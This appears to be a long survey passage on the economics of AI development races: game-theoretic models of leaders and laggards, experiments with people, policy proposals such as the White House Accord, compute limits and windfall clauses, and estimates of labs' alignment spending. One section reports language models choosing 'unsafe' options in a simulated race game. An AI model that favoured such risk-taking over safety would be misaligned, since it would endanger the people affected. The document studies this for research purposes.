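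Once the laggard drops out, the leader is no longer under competitive pressure to move quickly. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. An AI developer in that position could spend as much time on alignment research and testing as a monopolist would.

When progress depends partly on luck, the laggard has a reason to keep going, so the leader relaxes less. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race with uncertain progress and found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that effort rises as the gap closes. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran a patent race in a laboratory and also found that players put in the most effort on average when they were tied. Effort in these races means work towards winning,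 so an AI leader that behaved this way would have the least time to spare for alignment when a rival was close, but it would keep working to win even with a comfortable lead.

Because a catastrophe would be shared, a leader that goes too fast can destroy its rival's business as well as its own, so both may be better off slowing down together even if neither gains any ground. If a laggard gives up, the leader could still cause a disaster on its own. AI laggards also have less reason to give up than laggards in a patent race, since they can sell a second-best system.

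### A race in which the leader can wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in September 2026, models two profit-seeking developers that can switch at any moment to any speed between a pause and full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed.

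A disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits is possible only when the more capable system is above the threshold, and the risk can grow with the distance above it. Pausing does not remove the risk immediately, because the existing system stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

A developer's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose that at full speed, a developer's own progress adds 100 percentage points a year to its profit growth and its rival's progress takes away 80. The threshold rises at half of full speed. A developer can "pace" by moving at the same speed as the threshold. These invented numbers give the following growth in its profit each year, for as long as there is no disaster:

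| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 20% | 60% |
| Developer paces | −30% | 10% |

If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- Below 10% a year, the developers race. Racing together gives each of them 10 points more growth than pacing together, which outweighs the danger.
- Between 10% and 50% a year, both would rather pace together than race together. But a developer whose rival will race regardless loses 50 points of growth by pacing, which is more than the risk it avoids. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria.
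- Above 50% a year, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing no longer is.

More generally, if *g* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the growth from a developer's own progress and *β* is the growth lost to its rival's, the two cut-offs are

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

When one developer is ahead, pacing requires more of the leader. The laggard races until it catches up. The leader advances to its preferred distance above the threshold, which may be where it already is, and then waits. Once the laggard and the threshold have both caught up, the two developers pace together. By then the leader has given up its whole lead in return for safety. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader races forever instead, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed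 to the danger for too long.

In the middle range, a leader risks waiting for a rival that never slows down, but the resulting loss can be minor. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead waits for such a rival, then resumes racing, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Neither developer in the model can change how fast the threshold rises, so the model covers restraint but not the funding of alignment research. It does show how faster research could affect restraint. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cut-offs in the example would fall from 10% and 50% a year to 4% and 20%. Two developers facing a risk of 8% a year could then agree to pace, whereas at the slower rate both would have preferred to race. If one developer could pay for that research, the other would benefit equally without paying, because the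 same threshold applies to both.

### Secrecy and late news

Pacing is harder to sustain when developers can't see each other's latest systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case where a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A developer can use that time to race in secret, and it keeps the resulting lead even after its rival notices and starts racing too.

How long models stay hidden matters only when the risk is in the middle range. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing would survive a risk of 12% a year only if models stayed hidden for less than about three months. At 20% a year, it would survive delays of up to about 14 months. A developer may therefore gain by letting outside evaluators report on its unreleased models, because its rivals then have less reason to fear a secret race.

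An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models developers that cannot restart once they stop. The danger in that model comes from advancing, so it ends when both have stopped. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because a developer that stops there knows its rival will stop too. Competition can still lead them to go further than a monopolist would.

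That limit can disappear if developers take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. With a somewhat shorter delay, they eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they can overshoot the limit.

Whether developers stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh model two developers who would both prefer to stop together immediately, but each suspects that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can even do harm when trust is moderate, because it tempts each developer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

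### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In the middle range of the Fudenberg and Koh model, a developer does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races. This is a problem of trust, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The AI race is often described instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

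The same race can take either form, depending on how dangerous it is. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a developer, a rival's safe win is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −40 and a joint pause is worth 0. Two racers are equally likely to win, and the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one races or both do. A developer's average payoffs are then:

| Risk of catastrophe | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
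|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5 | −13 | −4 |
| 30% | 0 | −5 | −19 | −12 |
| 50% | 0 | −15 | −25 | −20 |

At a risk of 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20%, a developer does better to pause if its rival has paused, so the choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to do so. At a 30% risk, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to pause, and at a 50% risk, a 25% likelihood is enough.

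Roussel and colleagues find that the size of the lead also matters. Their model of two countries includes a case like this one, where pausing depends on trust, but if the catastrophe is bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. Two rivals could move from one kind of game to another as the gap between them changes.

Some public statements fit the trust version. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei, who later called for a slower pace across the industry, agreed. These answers are weak evidence, since a developer that intended to race regardless of what its rivals did could say the same thing.

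Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous catastrophe may not deter a developer from racing, because it would suffer the same loss if its rival caused the catastrophe. In the table, a developer whose rival is racing gains 9, 7 or 5 by racing as well, depending on the risk. Those gains would be the same if a catastrophe were worth −4,000 instead of −40.

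Tan applies this to the decision to deploy a system that people may not be able to control. The payoffs to the developer that deploys first and to its rival are

first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

where *V* is the system's value, *π* is the chance that it is aligned, *S* is the share of its value that goes to the rival, *D* is each side's loss in a catastrophe and *I* is the cost of deploying. The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better as soon as

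*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the rival gets a tenth of its value. Each developer would rather deploy first once the system is worth $156 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion, deploying loses money on average unless the system is worth at least $417 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each of them $10 trillion, the break-even value rises to $2.9 trillion, but the developers would still deploy at $156 billion. Tan calls the range between $156 billion and the break-even value the "suicide region".

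The argument depends on Tan's assumption that if a developer waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the moment the developer would have. If the rival instead deployed a year later, with an 85% chance of alignment rather than 80%, waiting would save each developer $500 billion on average when a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, so the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal.

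Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two sides decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. Both sides can show restraint if a catastrophe would harm them more than being first would benefit them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rival would still respond to restraint or has already committed to deploying.

A developer can also hurry because it believes its system is safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its system is five percentage points more likely to be aligned gains an extra $500 billion by going first, if a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Alignment research that a developer keeps to itself could create this premium, so doing more of it might make the developer less willing to slow down.

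### Spending a lead on alignment

A more hopeful argument is that a careful developer should get ahead and then use its lead to work on alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that a healthy American lead over China would leave room for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the leading American developer slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Amodei has also argued that Anthropic should compete at the frontier because doing so gives it influence over the industry's safety standards.

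Race models give the argument some support. When the leader knows the gap, the level of safety it can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader sometimes pauses even though its rival races. A leader also has the most relevant models to study and the best automated researchers.

But a leader may not know how big its lead is. Suppose a lab thinks its lead is equally likely to be two, four or eight months. The average is nearly five months, yet if the lab spends three months on alignment, it has a one-in-three chance of losing first place. To be sure of staying ahead, it must spend less than two months.

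The lead may also last only about a week, as Claude Fable 5.2's did. An American leader may be months ahead of Chinese rivals but barely ahead of American ones. Aschenbrenner's argument is about the national lead, which one company cannot use up alone without another American company overtaking it.

A leader might also use its lead to build a bigger one. The leader in *Racing with Uncertainty* does roughly this, working harder than the laggard. A lab that plans to slow down later can decide each month that one more month of racing would give it a safer margin. If its rivals adopt the same plan, they all speed up, even though only one of them can have the lead.

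Racing for a lead may take away more research time than the lead provides. Suppose racing brings dangerous systems forward by a year and gives the winner a four-month lead. Even if the winner spends the whole lead on alignment, there are eight fewer months for research than without the race. Racing could still be worthwhile if research went more than three times as fast in those final four months as it would have in the 12 months lost to racing.

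So the case for using a lead to do alignment research depends heavily on automated researchers, and on whether people can check their work quickly. That case could also weaken the incentive to fund alignment research now, since a developer that expects to do the work later may see little reason to pay for it today. But the developer would need an experienced team already in place to make good use of a lead of a few months.

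### How people respond to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their two-player experiment to see what makes people choose speed over safety. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, while a player could earn at most 2.4 points in a single round. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

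The cap changes the kind of game that people are playing. If each player had to make the same choice in every round, a race of average length would pay the following number of points:

| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a cap of 10%, the unsafe option is always better, and both players do slightly better if both race than if both play safe. The higher caps create a trust problem, at least for players who never change their choice.

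People responded to the cap much less than these payoffs might suggest. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time with a cap of 10%, and 56% with either of the higher caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict unsafe choices in the race.

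The clearest pattern was that players responded in kind to their rivals' choices. In the simpler analyses of 2,888 decisions, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round.

The link between falling behind and unsafe choices was much weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). Without the player's first-round choice in the analysis, the *p*-value was 0.113, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often. This may be because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players in front include many who were already inclined to take risks.

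The experiment therefore supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals better than the idea that laggards cut corners. Its stakes were small, with a bonus of at most £5, and players could not fund research that would make later choices safer.

Han and other colleagues have used evolutionary models to study AI races since at least 2020. In these models, players tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate the best strategy. The version for this experiment has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, and start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always unsafe does best with a cap of 10%. Starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%.

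With the model's standard settings, unsafe play falls from 98% at a cap of 60% to 2% at a cap of 90%, but people showed no such drop. The model comes closer to human behaviour only when its players often act at random and give little weight to who earns more.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, they chose the unsafe option this often:

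| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

On average, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its choices were much less sensitive to its rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option far less often than people did, but its rival's last move was still the best predictor of its choices, as it was for people.

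A model's position had no consistent effect on how often it chose the unsafe option. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose the unsafe option 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal, like the puzzling result for people, occurs because a player that often chooses the unsafe option is more likely to be leading.

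It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than position did. Describing the executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

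## How the number of rivals and the size of the prize matter

Most of the races described so far had two players and a fixed prize. At least five developers are at the AI frontier, and nobody knows what winning would be worth. The number of rivals and the size of the prize can change how much a developer spends on safety, even if its rank stays the same.

### Splitting an industry among more firms

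*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

Firms expect to gain from AGI on average only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms, they expect to lose but still race. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

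A simplified race with invented numbers has the same properties. Each firm's chance of reaching AGI in a given year is proportional to what it spends on speed. The risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If it spent everything on speed, a poor firm would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and a rich firm would take one. When all the firms are alike, they choose these levels of risk:

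| Number of firms | Risk if all are poor | Risk if all are rich | What each firm expects from the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | A gain |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | A gain |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | Nothing |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | A loss |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | A loss |

Splitting one rich firm into ten poor ones doubles both the risk and the industry's total spending on speed. With five rich firms, each expects to lose 0.13 by racing and 0.26 by dropping out, because the other four would keep racing and it could no longer win.

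In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than a critical number (three in the example), and more dangerous if there are more. With one or two firms in the example, AGI is good for them on average, so they want to avoid delay. A richer firm loses less time by shifting a given share of its budget to safety, so it shifts more. With five firms, AGI is bad for them on average, so they welcome delay. The same shift causes less delay when a firm is richer, so it has less reason to make it.

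Even in a crowded race, having more money than its rivals makes a developer more careful. If one of the five poor firms in the example becomes ten times richer, it cuts its risk from 27% to 20%, because it now has a good chance of winning and more to lose. Its four rivals raise theirs to 28%. If all five become richer, they all end up at 28%, so money that flows into the whole industry does not make developers more careful. The example supports the hypothesis that leaders invest more, provided that the leader is the richest developer. However, each firm's spending protects only its own system, so this is safety effort and not alignment research.

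These results complicate proposals to limit computing power. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also help despite adding a competitor, because private firms might become more careful in response.

Polborn's earlier model, in which the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, gives a different answer about extra rivals. A player's incentive to loosen its precautions in Polborn is proportional to

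(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*))

where *N* is the number of players and *w* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth a tenth of that loss, going from two players to three reduces the incentive by about 10%, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. If winning is worth ten times the loss, the same change increases the incentive by 23%. Whether an extra rival makes the race more dangerous can therefore depend on the prize.

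### The contest and the hazard externality

Competing labs have two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* measures each separately. The first is the contest for the commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one lab's speed that falls on others. With three equal labs, two thirds of the industry's losses from one lab's extra speed fall on its rivals.

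In Gan's race model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. It spends a fixed 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The race covers the same period of AI development as Gan's single-lab model. At the end, the winner takes half of the industry's value as a prize, and the labs keep the other half whoever wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the industry's entire value. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

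If a rule delayed every lab by a month, the delay would cost them only the 0.25% a month by which they discount the future. A lab that delays alone also loses ground in the contest, and it counts only a third of the reduction in danger. It therefore accepts another month only if this lowers the total danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much an early arrival helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. In the main example, the threshold is 8.3% a month, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest.

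A common rule that bound every lab would remove both reasons to hurry. These are the results with each of them present or absent:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

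Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only the last 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are the same inputs as in the single-lab model, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research, so the contest's large role is partly an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. If that chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality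 would push labs past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

The 69-month delay is also hard to take literally, because labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way and so lose no revenue by waiting. If the delay is capped at 12 months, labs spend 7.7% on research under the best common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 47%.

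Adding a rival has much the same effect as enlarging the prize. With two labs instead of three, research falls to 11% of computing power and the risk to 53%. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers them to 8% and 49%. Adding a fourth lab, or raising the prize to three quarters of the industry's value, raises research to the 95% maximum and the risk to 81%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument about the size of the prize for countries, without a formal model.

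### What more safety research would do

Gan's model shows how labs would respond if they had to spend more on alignment research, but not whether competition makes them spend less, because each lab's safety share is fixed. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%, compared with 5.8% under the speed rule alone.

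More productive safety research has a similar effect. If labs learned 25% more from each month of research, the risk would fall to 63% at their original speed. But labs would speed up, so the risk would fall to 66% instead. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found, and it cancels only about a quarter of the benefit.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason research and restraint are hard to separate. Much safety research evaluates risk so that a developer can know when its systems are becoming too dangerous. That information is much less useful if the developer cannot slow down in response. A developer under heavy competitive pressure may therefore have less reason to fund evaluation research, even if it can afford to. This argument applies less to research that makes a system safer without delaying its development or release.

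### One lab's restraint and full openness

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's main example, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Imposing the 25% safety share on every lab, with no limit on speed, does slightly better than one lab slowing down alone.

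UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, but in Gan their response depends on the size of the prize. When three labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

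In theory, full openness would slow labs to the same pace as a common rule on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward, so each would take into account all the danger its own research added to the industry.

In practice, openness would be less effective, because labs could publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. Publishing only alignment research would reduce the danger but would not have this effect on speed, because a lab could still get ahead with secret capability research.

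### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

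1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text suggests that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

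The Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, although a poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) had just found that 55% of Americans thought slowing it would be good. Gan doesn't expect the Accord to slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but leave each lab free to choose its pace. Labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to limit speed, because each would gain by breaking it.

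The audits could still increase safety effort. They might also help labs trust one another, which matters if each lab would slow down as long as its rivals did too, as in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the results, and unpublished results cannot reassure rivals. The Accord also gives developers little new reason to fund research on superhuman systems, because a company could have all four layers in place without doing any such research.

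### Limits on computing power for research

A rule on how AI companies use their computing power would directly affect the speed of AI development. Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that each company log and classify all its computing work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

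In Gan's scenario, a 20% limit on every lab would lengthen the race from 18 months to about 23 and a half months. The chance of catastrophe would be between 52% and 66%, so this seemingly severe limit would remove much less of the danger than the ideal common rule.

Companies would have good reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could mislabel its research or run it on outside chips. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

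The definition of capability research would strongly affect alignment research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes systems more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Under a strict limit, a method that made models both more honest and more useful would compete for the same 20% as ordinary capability experiments. Alignment research with little effect on capabilities would not count towards the limit, and it would become cheaper because the company would have spare chips. This could move money from alignment research that pays for itself to the kind the market underfunds. But it could discourage work on scalable oversight, which is closely tied to capabilities.

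### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows the gap chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a clause, enmity in that formula becomes

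*e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *dt*)

where *e* is the original enmity, *t* is the share of the prize that the winner donates and *d* is how much less companies value a donated dollar than one they keep.

In the earlier example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If both companies pledge to donate half of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents whoever wins, enmity falls to 0.56. The leader then raises its safety to 0.54, which cuts the chance of disaster to 46%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, even though it will give away half its winnings, and the laggard's rises from zero to 0.22. If they pledged three quarters, the leader would choose complete safety.

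Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits alone. They find that companies gain more from such a clause when the race is more dangerous, so companies have the most reason to join when the clause is most needed. Companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

The main weakness is enforcement, because a company with superhuman AI might be powerful enough to ignore its promise or disrupt the courts. A laggard that expects this has no reason to change its behaviour. A credible promise could encourage alignment research as well as safety effort, because a laggard that expected to benefit from the winner's success would have more reason to publish research the winner could use.

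A windfall clause leaves each company free to choose its speed, unlike a limit on research. It weakens the contest, but a company would still ignore part of the danger it creates for others. Liability instead addresses this hazard externality.

### The case for more rivals

Competition can also make developers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accidents, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. Tsoy's travel agencies behaved this way. But the same article argues that companies neglect long-range research on catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. More rivals may therefore lead developers to spend more on making products reliable and less on controlling superhuman systems.

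Reducing the number of developers would create other dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites warnings that a company with a decisive advantage in AI could turn economic dominance into political control. A single company might still not be careful enough. In the models of race and restraint, a monopolist still takes risks for profit and counts only its own losses. Gan's common rule similarly maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores harm to everyone else.

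A common rule would let several developers compete without having to race, but they may support one for selfish reasons. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may call for regulation because it would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. That would benefit both leaders and laggards. A leader might also want rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. Outside audits and board committees, for example, take a larger share of a small developer's budget because their costs don't shrink in proportion to company size.

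Limiting every developer to the same share of its computing power for research could protect a leader in the same way. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI. If OpenAI used 20% of its computing power for capability research, SpaceXAI could match it by using 57% of its own. A 20% limit on both would prevent this, and SpaceXAI would also need enough customers to use the chips it could no longer put into research. A limit on the total amount of computing power used for research would instead mainly restrict the developers with the most computing power.

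## What frontier developers spend on alignment research

Any limit on computing power for research would require developers to account for how they use their chips, which would also show how much each developer spends on alignment research. For now, outsiders have to estimate this from computing power, staff numbers, money and publications.

Each of these measures misses something. Computing power is a poor measure of research that depends more on thinking than on computation. Staff counts leave out AI systems, which do a growing share of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task while people supervised. Job advertisements are easy to count, but as Epoch AI points out, they show the roles a company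 wants to fill, not the staff it has. Company accounts usually give one figure for all research, and publications leave out whatever a company keeps secret.

### What counts as safety

The word "safety" causes more trouble than any of these gaps. It can cover alignment research, filters that stop customers from misusing a product, monitoring of a company's own AI agents, and policy work. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, uses 40% of its computing power to serve customers and 45% for capability research. Another 8% goes to research that makes models both safer and more capable, 2% to alignment research with little effect on capabilities, and 5% to safeguards and monitoring. Alder could truthfully publish any of these figures:

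| What Alder counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research with little effect on capabilities | All computing power | 2% |
| Alignment research with little effect on capabilities | Computing power for research | 3.6% |
| All research that makes models safer | Computing power for research | 18% |
| All research that makes models safer, plus safeguards and monitoring | All computing power | 15% |

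A rival that reported 10% could be doing much more alignment research than Alder or much less.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary between alignment and capability research too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would count doubtful cases as capability research. Dean and Larsen propose disclosures that would list safeguards against misuse separately from research with little effect on capabilities, which would stop a company from presenting product filters as alignment research.

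### Anthropic's 6%

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, describes how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the main result, that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

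According to IT之家, Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers (models that screen for dangerous content). Alder's figure under similar rules would be the 3.6% in the second row. However, Anthropic's estimate covers safety research in general, which may include a good deal of work on current models.

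Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does, so a 6% share of the chips doesn't measure safety's share of the effort. A single week may be unrepresentative too. If safety research uses a constant 60 of a lab's 1,000 units of computing power, its share is 6%, but a training run that adds 500 units would cut that share to 4% even though safety research still uses 60.

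The reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing power used for research done by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's automated researchers work disproportionately on safety. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing power used for AI-driven work, in which case it would not measure safety research.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly $300 million of computing in the quarter. That is a little under 2% of the quarter's revenue, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If research took only a third of the spending, the estimate falls to $200 million.

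The closest figure from OpenAI is the roughly 20% overhead for monitoring, but that is safety effort, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Staff estimates are available for OpenAI and xAI. The best proxy for Google DeepMind's spending is its publications, and the best for Meta and the Chinese developers is outside ratings.

### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, Olson (2026) writes that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. She estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

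Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", although alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The number of people studying how to control superhuman systems could be far below 373.

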